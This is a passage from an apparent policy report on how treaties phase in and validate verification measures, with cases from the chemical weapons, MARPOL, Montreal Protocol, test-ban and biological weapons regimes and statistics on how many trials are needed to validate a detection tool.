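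The Conference did not stop the inspections, and they began in 2000. By the end of 1999, 49 states had declared 3,502 of these plant sites, of which 3,355 were open to inspection. Those 3,355 made up about 88 per cent of all industrial sites open to inspection, excluding the few that handle the most dangerous chemicals.

A decision to postpone would have needed consensus or, failing that, two thirds of the members present and voting. If all 102 states at the session had voted, a delay would have needed 68 votes, so 35 states could have prevented it. If the clause had instead required a decision to begin, 35 states could have kept inspectors out under the same voting rule.

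Part IX also contains something close to an experiment. Three paragraphs gave the same session three decisions to make, with different defaults:

- Paragraph 22, on the start of inspections, took effect if the Conference did nothing.
- Paragraph 24 let the Conference decide how to divide inspections between the phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine plants and the rest. Otherwise the organization's technical staff would decide.
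- Paragraph 25 said that the Conference "shall decide" how members could propose plants for inspection. It had no default, and members were still arguing about this a decade later.

The stronger verb had less effect than the two defaults. But the paragraph 25 question was also more awkward, because it concerned one state's power to propose another's factories for inspection. The staff could select plants without such proposals, so nobody was in a hurry to settle it.

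This case is better evidence for a delayed start than for a clause about new technology. The inspectors used methods they already knew, and the treaty limited how intrusive the visits could be. A plant gets five days' notice, an inspection normally lasts at most 24 hours, and the state may limit access to sensitive areas. The combined yearly limit for these plants and those handling the least restricted listed chemicals is three inspections plus 5 per cent of the state's declared sites of both kinds, up to 20. A state with 100 such sites therefore faces at most eight inspections a year. Governments might have fought harder over a start date for more intrusive measures.

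### Two dates for cleaner ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, regulates ships' exhaust gases through Annex VI of MARPOL, its main treaty on pollution from ships. In October 2008 the parties rewrote the annex and set dates for two limits, each with a review before it took effect.

The sulphur limit for the fuel of every ship was to fall from 3.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent on 1 January 2020. Refineries would have to produce much more low-sulphur fuel, and in 2008 nobody knew whether they would. The annex therefore required a review of fuel supply by 2018, with the help of a group of experts. The new limit would start in 2020 unless the parties then decided that ships could not comply, in which case it would start on 1 January 2025.

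The IMO commissioned its study early. In 2016 a team led by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft concluded that refineries could supply enough fuel, but a rival study, paid for by shipowners' and oil-industry associations, found that they could not. That October the IMO's environment committee kept the 2020 date, which gave refiners and shipowners more than three years to prepare.

The limit took effect on time. The IMO later counted only 55 reports in 2020 of ships unable to find compliant fuel, in a world fleet of about 60,000. This does not quite prove the optimists right, because the pandemic cut demand for fuel within weeks of the limit taking effect. Demand for the new fuel was also lower because ships could keep burning the old fuel if they cleaned their exhaust with scrubbers.

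The strictest nitrogen oxide limit applies only in designated coastal areas and only to ships built on or after 1 January 2016. For the large, slow engines of cargo ships, it is 3.4 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with 17 under the first standard. The annex required the IMO to review the technology between 2012 and 2013 and to adjust the date if necessary.

The experts reported that suitable equipment, mainly catalysts that treat the exhaust, would be available in time. Russia still asked for a five-year delay, and in May 2013 the committee provisionally agreed to move the date to 2021. But a change to the annex needs a second meeting, and by the spring of 2014 the United States and other opponents had obtained a compromise. The 2016 date stayed for the existing areas around North America and in the US Caribbean. In any area created later, the limit would apply only to ships built after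 the area was designated, or from a later date if the parties set one. The date set for the Baltic and the North Sea, which became such areas later, was 2021.

The technical finding was therefore favourable in both cases, but only the sulphur date was left unchanged. The sulphur clause allowed one alternative date, 2025, and specified the ground for choosing it. The nitrogen clause allowed a delay "if proven necessary" but did not limit its length or specify the reasons for it. The sulphur limit also had wide support from shipowners who had begun to plan for it and did not want competitors using cheap fuel.

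A limit that applies only to new equipment takes years to have much effect. If ships last 25 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, a rule for new ships covers another 4 per cent of the fleet each year, reaching 20 per cent after five years and half after twelve and a half. Owners can also avoid the limit by having keels laid before it starts, because MARPOL counts a ship as built when the yard lays its keel. Yards laid many keels in late 2015 for ships they would finish much later. Buyers could similarly stock up on AI chips before a rule for new chips takes effect.

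### When silence or a majority binds

The compromise on nitrogen oxides became law through tacit acceptance, without 80 or so parliaments ratifying it. Under MARPOL, two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt a change to an annex, and the meeting sets a period of at least ten months for objections. The change takes effect six months after that period ends, unless objections come from a third of the parties or from a smaller group that controls half the world's merchant tonnage. If fewer parties object, the change takes effect for all the others. The nitrogen amendment took 17 months from adoption to entry into force.

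Shipping diplomats invented this procedure because the old one did not work. The 1960 convention on safety at sea required two thirds of its members to accept each amendment explicitly. Members adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none ever took effect. Governments mostly agreed with them but had not completed the paperwork. Under the 1974 convention that replaced it, silence counted as acceptance.

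A state gains little by objecting. Ports apply the rules to visiting ships under any flag, so a ship from an objecting country would still have to comply in the ports of states that had accepted the change. Few weapons treaties could rely on anything similar, because facilities such as missile factories stay in their own country.

Tacit acceptance has also spread a device used for monitoring, the automatic identification system, which broadcasts a ship's name, position and course. In December 2000 the IMO required larger ships to carry one, and the rule took effect in July 2002. After the attacks of September 2001, governments brought forward the deadlines for installing them, and most of these ships had to have one by the end of 2004. States accepted the device mainly to prevent collisions and protect their own ports, but analysts now use the signals to look for smuggling and sanctions evasion,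 although a captain can switch the system off.

The Montreal Protocol goes further when its parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already controls, because the decision binds even those that voted against it. Under Article 2(9), which calls this change an adjustment, the parties must first try for consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide, provided that the majority includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The decision takes effect for every party, normally six months after the depositary circulates it. A party that rejects it can avoid it only by leaving the treaty.

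According to a United Nations handbook, the parties used this power at their Second and Fourth Meetings. In 1990 they replaced a plan to halve the use of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the phase-out forward to 1996 for developed countries. They have reached every adjustment by consensus, but a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to bargain over the terms instead of refusing.

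An adjustment can change how much of a chemical the parties may use and when, but adding a chemical to the treaty takes an amendment that each state must ratify. Similarly, under the test-ban treaty, a simplified change can move a station but cannot add a monitoring technology. Governments seem willing to give up their veto over the details of an existing commitment, but much less willing to give it up over a new one.

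### Does the default explain the outcome?

Years in the table run from each text's entry into force, which for the two ship limits means July 2010.

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | If nobody decides | Outcome | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, goods made with CFCs | Feasibility finding | The parties | No ban | "Not feasible" in 1993, and no ban | Almost 5 to the answer |
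| Minamata, methylate and ethylate | Feasibility finding, then five years | The Conference, by consensus | Mercury stays legal | Found feasible in 2023, ban due in 2028 | 6 to the finding, 11 to the ban |
| Minamata, vinyl chloride | Feasibility finding, then five years | The Conference, by consensus | Mercury stays legal | No finding | 9 so far |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, other plants | Start of the fourth year | The Conference, which could stop it | Inspections start | Started in 2000 | 3 |
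| MARPOL, sulphur | 2020, after a review | The parties, who could choose 2025 | 2020 stands | Started in 2020 | 9½ |
| MARPOL, nitrogen oxides | 2016, after a review | The parties, by amendment | 2016 stands | 2016 in North America, 2021 in the Baltic and North Sea | 5½ and 10½ |

All three duties with a fixed date started, though one started late in some waters. Of the three that depended on a finding that the technology was ready, one has been triggered. This fits the idea that the default determines whether a duty starts, but six cases are few, and drafters do not choose defaults at random. They tend to set a date when they expect the technology to arrive and to require a finding when they doubt it. Duties with a fixed date would then start more often even if the default had no effect.

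The readiness of the technology is enough to explain two of the outcomes, whatever the default. Methylate producers could do without mercury, and the parties said so even though the default favoured doing nothing. Nobody could trace CFC solvent in a finished circuit board, so a fixed date in Article 4(4) would have produced a ban that customs officers could not enforce.

Whether a duty starts by default matters more when the evidence is disputed. In both the sulphur and the vinyl chloride cases, experts disagreed about whether industry could cope, with interested parties on both sides. The sulphur limit went ahead and the mercury finding did not, as the defaults would predict. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance in such a dispute that some state will block any decision by consensus. A duty that needs a decision to start then has at most a 20 per cent chance of starting at that meeting,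 while a duty that starts unless the parties agree to stop it has at least an 80 per cent chance.

But shipping companies everywhere paid for cleaner fuel, while the cost of new catalysts would fall almost entirely on China. The MARPOL parties could also have decided by vote, whereas China had a veto. So the default may have mattered less than whether the country with most to lose could block a decision. The two explanations overlap, because a veto is most useful to a state that prefers the default.

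The clause can also affect whether a technology becomes ready. Refiners invested partly because the 2020 date was firm, and their investment helped create the supply that made the date workable. The vinyl chloride clause may have discouraged investment, because any Chinese company that ran a plant successfully on gold catalysts would supply evidence for a ban on its neighbours' mercury plants, and perhaps on its own older ones. Companies also had no deadline to invest for. The demonstration project still went ahead with money from an international environmental fund, and the treaty separately obliges parties to support research into mercury-free catalysts.

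Fixed dates can also fail when a technology is late, and they draw investment only if companies believe governments will keep to them. A 2004 convention required ships to treat their ballast water, which carries marine species between oceans, and set deadlines beginning in 2009. Too few approved treatment systems existed by then, so the IMO asked governments not to enforce the first deadline. The parties had postponed the deadlines repeatedly by the time the convention took effect in 2017.

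The sulphur clause seems the best model for a tool that is likely but not certain to work. Aldova and Brenn could require scanners from the third year, after engineers review them in the second. They could postpone the date once, by two years, if both agreed that the scanner had failed a written test. Brenn could not then delay the scanner by refusing to find it ready. But if the scanner did not work and Brenn insisted on the date anyway, Aldova would have to accept a useless device or leave the treaty, so the engineers who run the test should not answer to either government alone.

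## Expert groups and trials that show whether a tool works

Aldova and Brenn will not trust each other's engineers to judge the gate scanner, whether Brenn's declare it useless or Aldova's declare it ready. Similar distrust affected the first technical arguments over a test ban. In September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion to keep its radioactive products below ground. The Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons, announced that seismometers had not detected it beyond 400 kilometres. After an outcry among seismologists, described in *The GSE Story* (Console 2025), the estimate rose to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. That recording was also weak evidence, since it contained many other signals of similar size from the same day.

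In July 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva. The British delegation proposed up to 170 land stations, which would correctly identify about 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest. Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year, and American experts expected about 100. Both estimates suited the experts' own governments, because the Soviet Union wanted few inspectors on its territory and the United States wanted many there.

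### The Group of Scientific Experts

Experts kept meeting occasionally in Geneva until 1973. Two Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, then concluded that these meetings would never lead to anything concrete. Sweden and other countries pressed for a permanent group, and on 22 July 1976 the forum that later became the Conference on Disarmament set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its government-appointed members were to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links for sending their data and the centres for processing it.

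The group's first full report, in March 1978, proposed more than 50 stations and two levels of data. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. Level II was mainly the recording, which a station would send only on request. After small tests in 1980 and 1981, the group ran three worldwide trials. The 1995 column shows the situation in August 1996, except for the end date.

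| | 1984 | 1991 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale operation | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991, with 42 days of data | 1 January 1995 to February 2000 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 49 with stations, 60 in all |
| Data | Level I | Levels I and II | Mainly recordings |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | The same three and Canberra | Arlington, Virginia |

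In 1984 the stations sent their measurements over the weather services' telecommunications system. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), most measurements went out within a day. But many operators still typed messages by hand or fed them in on punched tape, and all three data centres struggled with badly coded messages. Some countries' telex lines were too slow to carry all the incoming traffic. A few stations reported more than 20 events a day and others fewer than one. The stations were unevenly spread because the network consisted of whatever stations the volunteers had. The group concluded that future stations must record digitally and meet common standards. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging Level II data as well, and the next trial included them.

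The 1991 trial produced about 65,000 signal detections, a fifth of which reached the four data centres after the deadline. The centres matched fewer than half of the detections to an earthquake or explosion. They compared results every day, but only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). About half the stations were in or around Europe, where they picked up quarry blasts, while Africa and South America had few. The group acknowledged that it had not yet addressed how to tell explosions from earthquakes, which was crucial for checking a test ban.

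For the next trial the group replaced the four centres with one, probably partly because the centres had disagreed in 1991. It also designed a network for the trial, with about 50 primary stations and 100 to 150 auxiliary ones.

After the 1995 trial had run for a year and a half, the group reported on it in the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996). The single centre had run almost without interruption and could handle the volume of data the treaty's network would produce. The communication links cost more than necessary, the system needed better security and more back-up equipment, and estimates of an event's depth and strength were still poor. The network's sensitivity also varied greatly from region to region. The group expected it to even out as more planned stations joined, but based this on simulations,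 which are weaker evidence than a trial.

The draft treaty adopted the group's single data centre and its division of stations into primary and auxiliary. In August 1996, a month before the treaty opened for signature, 32 of the treaty's 50 primary stations and 38 of its 120 auxiliary stations were running in the trial. The negotiators' experts left out most of the trial's 90 auxiliary stations because too many were in North America, Europe and Australia. The trial's data centre in Arlington ran until February 2000, and its software moved to Vienna in stages until 2002.

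### Working before anyone was negotiating

In autumn 1984, the Conference on Disarmament's experts ran a worldwide trial of how to monitor a test ban, although the Conference could not agree that year on a mandate for a committee to consider one. The experts' mandate, renewed in 1979, covered technical measures that might later be used under a treaty. Formal negotiations began only in January 1994 and took about two and a half years.

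The negotiators began with a tested design for the largest of the treaty's four networks and people who knew it. According to Console, many of the group's members later joined the treaty organization's staff or represented their governments in Vienna. One of them, Svein Mykkeltveit of the Norwegian research institute NORSAR, helped plan the 1995 trial and worked for the treaty's verification group from 1997 to 2019.

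Early work may have had another advantage, because in 1984 no duty depended on the results and a government lost nothing if the trial went well. For mercury-free catalysts, by contrast, a ban on using mercury takes effect five years after a finding that the technology works. The IAEA also ran most of the field trials in Programme 93+2 before its Board took note of the plan.

The end of the Cold War did far more than the experts to make a test ban treaty possible. Taking part in trials also did not commit a government to the result. A plenary record of the Conference on Disarmament shows that India took part in the 1984 and 1991 trials and promised to join the next one, but India blocked the treaty in 1996.

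### Working Group B and the inspection exercises

Once the treaty was open for signature, its Preparatory Commission gave the technical work to Working Group B, in which experts and diplomats from the signatory states prepare recommendations for the Commission to approve. Dahlman, who had chaired the Group of Scientific Experts since 1983, became the working group's chairman. According to the CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997), ten task leaders drafted reports before the session, experts could comment from home, and the group then revised the drafts in informal meetings. The group set milestones for installing, testing, validating and accepting each part of the verification regime, and proposed taking over the ongoing trial on the same voluntary basis as before. It still meets, and NORSAR took part in its 65th session in 2025 (NORSAR, 2025).

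Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, on-site inspections have been harder to prepare than the monitoring network, because an inspection happens only after a suspicious event and the equipment must work wherever the event occurred. The treaty's organization, the CTBTO, tests the equipment in field exercises, in which inspectors search for signs of a fictional explosion while another team plays the inspected state. It held large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

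Between the two, experts met near Vienna in May 2011 to revise the draft list of equipment. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19* (Sweeney, 2011) describes their method. Experts first agree on how inspectors will use a device, because its specification depends on its use. They then write a draft specification, the organization buys equipment for testing and training, and the experts revise the specification based on the results. By 2011 the entries for cameras, position finding and aftershock monitoring were fairly complete. Those for radionuclide sampling and for multispectral imaging, which photographs the ground in several wavelengths, still needed considerable work, 15 years after the treaty opened for signature. Only the first Conference of the States Parties can approve the list, so until the treaty is in force the equipment is for exercises and training.

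### Scientific advisers to the chemical weapons organization

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 scientists, whom the Director-General of the OPCW appoints as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. When a subject needs more attention, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group that includes outside specialists. Recent groups have covered chemical forensics, which tries to trace a chemical to its source, and toxins produced by living things. The forensics group held its fifth meeting in Helsinki in June 2025, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Fifth Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working* (2025).

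A group on artificial intelligence started work on 1 January 2025, after a conference in Morocco the previous October on what AI could mean for the Convention (OPCW, 2025). It met three times that year, including once in Shanghai, and published its final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March 2026. The group had to consider what AI newly makes possible, how it could help the OPCW's own work, and what signs might reveal its misuse. Slides from OPCW (2026) list four subgroups, covering chemical prediction and production, data reliability, combining data from different sources, and simulation and training.

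The AI group took 15 months to assess a field and give advice, while the seismologists spent 20 years building and running a system. The OPCW can use advice of this kind to decide which AI tools deserve a trial, but inspectors could not rely on a tool in a dispute with a government until someone had measured how often it was wrong.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a scanner detects a banned missile with probability $p$, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it detects $n$ missiles in a row is $p^n$. If it does so, the lowest detection rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

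$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 29 trials and no misses, $p_{\min}$ is just over 0.90, so the trials support a claim that the scanner catches at least 90 per cent of missiles. Ten trials with no misses would support a claim of only 74 per cent.

The same rule applies to false alarms. To show that fewer than 1 per cent of permitted missiles set off the alarm, the testers need $0.99^n$ to be below 0.05, which takes 299 trials without a false alarm. To pass the test suggested earlier for Aldova and Brenn, 95 per cent detection with at most one false alarm in 200 crates, the tool would have to make no mistakes on 59 banned missiles and 598 permitted ones.

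| Largest error rate allowed | Trials needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Good tools often fail such tests. A scanner that catches 95 per cent of missiles exceeds the required 90 per cent but has only a 23 per cent chance of getting through 29 trials without a miss. One that catches 99 per cent passes three times out of four. Allowing a few misses helps but requires more trials. With one miss allowed, 46 trials support the same 90 per cent claim, and the scanner that catches 95 per cent has about a 32 per cent chance of passing.

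Bad tools can also pass if their makers can keep trying. A scanner that catches exactly 90 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a single run of 29 trials, but a 38 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The treaty should therefore fix the number of attempts as well as the number of trials, and count the failed attempts.

The trials must also be independent of one another. If engineers scan the same missile 29 times on a mild afternoon, they learn very little about how the scanner performs on other missiles or in winter. The seismic trials had a similar problem in 1991, when half the stations were in or near Europe. More weeks of data from that network would not have shown how well it could monitor Africa.

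### Trials against someone who wants to cheat

All of this assumes that the missiles in the trials resemble those scanned at the gate, and a cheat will make sure that they do not. Suppose the scanner catches 99 per cent of banned missiles in ordinary crates but only 30 per cent of those behind a sheet of lead. If one trial crate in 20 has a lead sheet, the average detection rate is about 96 per cent. But if Brenn decides to cheat, it will put lead in every crate, and the scanner will catch only 30 per cent. Aldova therefore needs to know how well the scanner works against the best trick available to Brenn, which the average does not measure.

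A cheat can also do things that a cooperative tester does not. If Brenn has a copy of the scanner, it can try different arrangements until one turns the light green, and then use only that one. It can wait for a day when the machine is out of order, or tamper with the signal.

The seismic trials had this weakness because, as Console notes, they dealt mainly with natural earthquakes, which no one tries to conceal. Seismologists already knew that a state could muffle the signal of a small explosion, since the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had warned of this in a 1969 study. The participants also had no reason to send false data. The group nevertheless recommended ways of authenticating data in its 1996 report, and in 1997 Working Group B recommended authenticating everything the network sends.

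The best answer is probably to hire a team that would spend part of each trial trying to get a banned missile past the scanner, with time and money to prepare. The scanner would have to pass 29 trials against each method of evasion, so ten methods would take 290. The trials would also be blind, so the people reading the scanner would not know what was in the crate. The OPCW already tests its laboratories this way, by sending them samples without saying which chemicals are in them.

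A team hired to beat the scanner will not think of every trick a government could devise in five years. The more tricks it finds, the more its report would help a cheat. Aldova and Brenn could keep the details secret and publish only whether the scanner passed, but outsiders would then have to take the result on trust.

### How validation stalls

The Group of Scientific Experts had no budget of its own for its trials. Each country paid for its own stations and staff, and those with little money contributed little data. In the 1995 trial, a shortage of resources left the documentation incomplete and allowed little work on new seismological methods. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, wrote that recruiting participants had been harder and taken much longer than expected, and that money and technical help from individual countries had been essential. For example, Norway's NORSAR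 spent two years helping other countries connect their stations (Mykkeltveit, 1996, *NORSAR's contributions to increased participation in GSETT-3*). Because the trial relied on volunteers, its only data centre was in the United States, although scientists from many countries worked there. The Preparatory Commission, by contrast, had a budget from the start, with about \$12.6 million in 1997 for the network and the data centre.

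The group was slow to reach consensus. The 1984 trial ended in December, but the full report did not appear until July 1986. According to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), the group had agreed only on a provisional summary that March because so much of the text needed redrafting. It eased the problem by moving national findings into appendices that did not need everyone's agreement. Countries could then record their own views without delaying the rest of the report, but readers had to decide which views to believe.

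Government experts also bring their governments' arguments with them. At the same March session, some delegations said that the group's work was tied to progress towards a test-ban treaty and should take account of the state of the talks. Others replied that this was outside the group's technical responsibilities. The usual proposal is to use independent scientists, as the OPCW does. The seismologists themselves recommended in 1996 that qualified outsiders should periodically review the data centre's methods and products. Members of the biological weapons treaty sent government experts to study possible checks in the 1990s. Later, IAP (2024), a worldwide network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste for two days to show how an advisory body for the treaty might work. Independent experts are easier to believe, but governments can ignore them more easily than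 their own experts, because a government that has sent its own seismologist to a trial for years will find it awkward to reject the results.

The most serious problem arises when a successful validation triggers a duty, because a party that dislikes the duty then has a reason to keep the trials from ending. Without refusing anything, it can ask for a stricter pass mark, tests in colder weather or one more type of crate, and each request may be sensible. If a joint team can stage five trials a week, showing 90 per cent detection takes about six weeks and showing 99 per cent takes more than a year. If the party insists on 99.9 per cent, the trials last eleven and a half years.

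Proven cases of deliberate delay by a government are hard to find, because it looks just like caution. The request for criteria at the 2025 Minamata meeting could have been either. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It entered into force only in December 1990, after they had tried out measuring methods at each other's test sites and agreed on a new verification protocol.

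Drafters can make stalling harder by settling the details of the trials in advance. For the gate scanner, the treaty would state the number of trials, the number of errors allowed, the weather conditions and the date by which the trials must end. Each side would choose half of the evasion methods. A request for extra tests would not extend the deadline unless both governments agreed, and if Brenn failed to deliver missiles for a trial, the scanner would pass that trial. This would give Brenn a reason to deliver them, but it could also put an untested scanner into service, so Aldova also has reason to want the trials completed.

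## Review conferences as a route to stronger verification

Once trials have shown that a verification tool works, somebody has to decide whether to use it under the treaty. Many treaties leave such decisions to a review conference, where all the members meet every five or ten years to consider how the treaty is working. A duty to hold one would be a light burden for Aldova and Brenn, but under a treaty with no verification body, the conference may be the only regular occasion for discussing new tools.

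The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest test of this route. It has banned germ and toxin weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors or monitoring network. Its members have been trying to add verification through review conferences since 1991.

### What the clauses require

Three weapons treaties tell their reviews to consider new science, in nearly the same words.

| Treaty | First review | Later reviews | What the review "shall take into account" |
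|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article XII | Five years after entry into force | None required | "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention" |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII | Within a year of the end of the fifth year | After the tenth year, then every five years unless members decide otherwise | "any relevant scientific and technological developments" |
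| Test-ban treaty, Article VIII | Ten years after entry into force, unless a majority decides otherwise | Optional | "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to this Treaty" |

A conference can satisfy any of these clauses by reading a few background papers, without deciding whether to adopt a new method or giving reasons for ignoring one. The test-ban treaty, which is not in force, contains a stronger instruction about peaceful nuclear explosions. The text published by CTBTO requires the review to consider allowing them if any member asks. If the review agrees by consensus, it must start work on an amendment "without delay". The treaty has no similar provision for better sensors, so their supporters would have to use the ordinary procedures for change.

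A review conference's powers limit how it can respond to new science. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, it can make only political commitments and recommendations. Its agreed declarations can settle what the treaty means. In 1996, for example, members declared that the convention bans the use of biological weapons, although Article I mentions only developing, producing, stockpiling and acquiring them. But a declaration cannot oblige a state to admit inspectors. That requires an amendment or a new treaty, which binds only the states that accept it.

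A review conference can also start a negotiation by setting up a group with a mandate, though later governments may not honour that mandate.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the review is a special session of the same Conference that makes the organization's other decisions, so it could in principle make decisions as well. Changes to the annexes, however, follow a separate procedure. Inspections of ordinary chemical plants began by default in 2000, and the annex required the first review to re-examine them and "make recommendations". That review met in 2003 and did not change the annex.

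### A ban without inspectors

When diplomats negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention around 1970, most governments thought that germ weapons had little military value and that nobody could reliably check a ban. Under the treaty, a party that suspects cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

In 2022, Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, and took the accusation to a consultative meeting and to the UN Security Council. The meeting reached no consensus and the Council rejected Russia's draft resolution, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2022). The project also reported that experts familiar with peaceful biological research saw nothing in the published material inconsistent with it. There was no standing body of inspectors to visit the laboratories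 and report.

In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin did not acknowledge that the military was responsible until 1992. In 1986 the second review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention asked members to exchange information each year about laboratories and unusual outbreaks. This commitment was political and not legally binding, and in most years before 2020 fewer than half of the members sent anything.

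### The VEREX study

By the third review conference, in September 1991, the Cold War was ending and inspectors were searching Iraq for banned weapons. Many members wanted to negotiate verification measures, but the United States doubted that the convention could be verified. The conference settled on asking government experts to identify and examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth.

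VEREX examined 21 measures. Some worked from a distance, such as declarations, satellite surveillance and the monitoring of scientific publications. Others required people or instruments on site, such as interviews, audits, sampling, medical examinations and continuous monitoring. The experts assessed how well each measure could distinguish banned work from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it might affect research and commercial secrets.

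The experts agreed on a report in September 1993. No single measure could prove whether a site was breaking the rules, since the same fermenter can make vaccine one month and anthrax the next. Some measures would be more informative when used together, and the experts thought these combinations could strengthen the convention.

Invented numbers show why combinations help and how far. Suppose that an inspection uses three independent checks, and that each catches 40 per cent of violators but raises a false alarm at 10 per cent of innocent sites. If one alarm is enough for suspicion, the three together catch

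$$1-(1-0.4)^3 \approx 78\%$$

of violators, but they also cast suspicion on 27 per cent of innocent sites. Requiring two alarms out of three cuts the false alarms to 2.8 per cent and the detections to 35 per cent. In a world with 1,000 sites and two violators, the first rule would flag about 270 innocent sites, and the second about 28. Under either rule, most of the flagged sites would be innocent, so inspectors would need a further visit to sort them out.

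### The protocol and its collapse

Before the report could lead to a negotiation, a majority of members had to ask for a special conference. The conference met in September 1994 and set up an Ad Hoc Group to draft measures, including possible verification measures, for a legally binding instrument. The group started work in January 1995, again under Tóth.

The BWC Ad Hoc Group moved slowly. In March 1997 it had 38 new working papers to consider and was still discussing the possible structure of an instrument (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). It began work on a draft protocol that summer. In *Article IX*, Kenyon, Pearson and Sims compared the October 1999 draft with the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties. Like those treaties, the draft would have created an organization with a conference, an executive council and a technical secretariat. In 1998 negotiators had removed a reference to "international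 verification of compliance" from the organization's stated purposes. Kenyon, Pearson and Sims thought this was probably an accidental result of a dispute over technical cooperation and urged the group to restore the words. They also saw "a clear political will" to finish before the 2001 review conference.

In March 2001 Tóth offered a complete compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare certain facilities, opened some of these to randomly chosen visits, and allowed investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, told the group that the United States could not support the protocol and that changes to the text would not be enough. He gave several reasons:

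- The protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons.
- Visits and declarations would put national security information at risk, particularly about defences against germ weapons, as well as companies' trade secrets.
- It could weaken the export controls that the United States and its allies apply to dangerous organisms and equipment.

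Other delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States. On the last day of the review conference that December, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year and, when it reconvened, agreed only to hold annual meetings for discussion.

#### Which objections were technical?

Only the first American objection was mainly technical, and it partly agreed with VEREX, since both held that visits could not settle whether a site was innocent. VEREX thought that imperfect evidence was useful as it accumulated, while the American government thought that collecting it would create false confidence and burden honest countries. Neither side could prove its case, because no experiment had tested the protocol's full set of measures against a state trying to cheat. Several countries had run practice visits, but with cooperative hosts.

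The other two objections would have applied even if the visits had detected every violation, because a thorough inspection of a vaccine plant reveals more of its secrets than a poor inspection does. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between detection and exposure. It was acute for the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry and a large biodefence programme. Six weeks after Mahley's statement, the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment, to see how easily others could do it.

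Critics pointed out that American negotiators had pressed for narrower declarations and less intrusive visits, which weakened the protocol, before their government rejected it as weak. This criticism has some merit, but a government can consistently believe that a strong protocol would expose too much and a weak one would detect too little. If both were true, better drafting in Geneva would not have produced an acceptable text.

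### The working group of 2022

The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. Cuba had proposed a group to strengthen the convention through a binding protocol, according to a document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The conference instead gave its Working Group a broader and softer mandate to "identify, examine and develop" measures on seven subjects, including science, transparency, and compliance and verification. Binding measures were only a possibility. The group had 15 days of meetings a year until 2026 and had to work by consensus. The next review conference would "decide on any further action".

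The conference had hoped that the group would finish by the end of 2025. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), one of a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, recorded that the December session ended without a final report. During that session, CBW Events noted that one delegation was either very concerned about the quality of the text or deliberately using up time instead of blocking consensus, and it was hard to tell which from the room.

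If the BWC Working Group succeeds, the likely result on verification is another open-ended group, which its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) recommends. The new group would spend about 20 days a year developing "concrete compliance and verification measures", again by consensus, and report to the review conference after next. It would consider declarations, on-site and off-site checks, investigations, and new technology that might make other measures possible. Members could run voluntary trials with industry and send the group the results. The draft also recommends that any measures be adaptable, so that they stay effective as threats change.

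That later review conference is due in 2032, 41 years after the one that ordered the VEREX study. If a negotiation started then and took as long as the Ad Hoc Group's, a text would be ready around 2039. Members could move faster by calling a special conference, as they did in 1994. In August 2026 the Working Group's chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, suggested looking for decisions that the 2027 conference could carry out immediately, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

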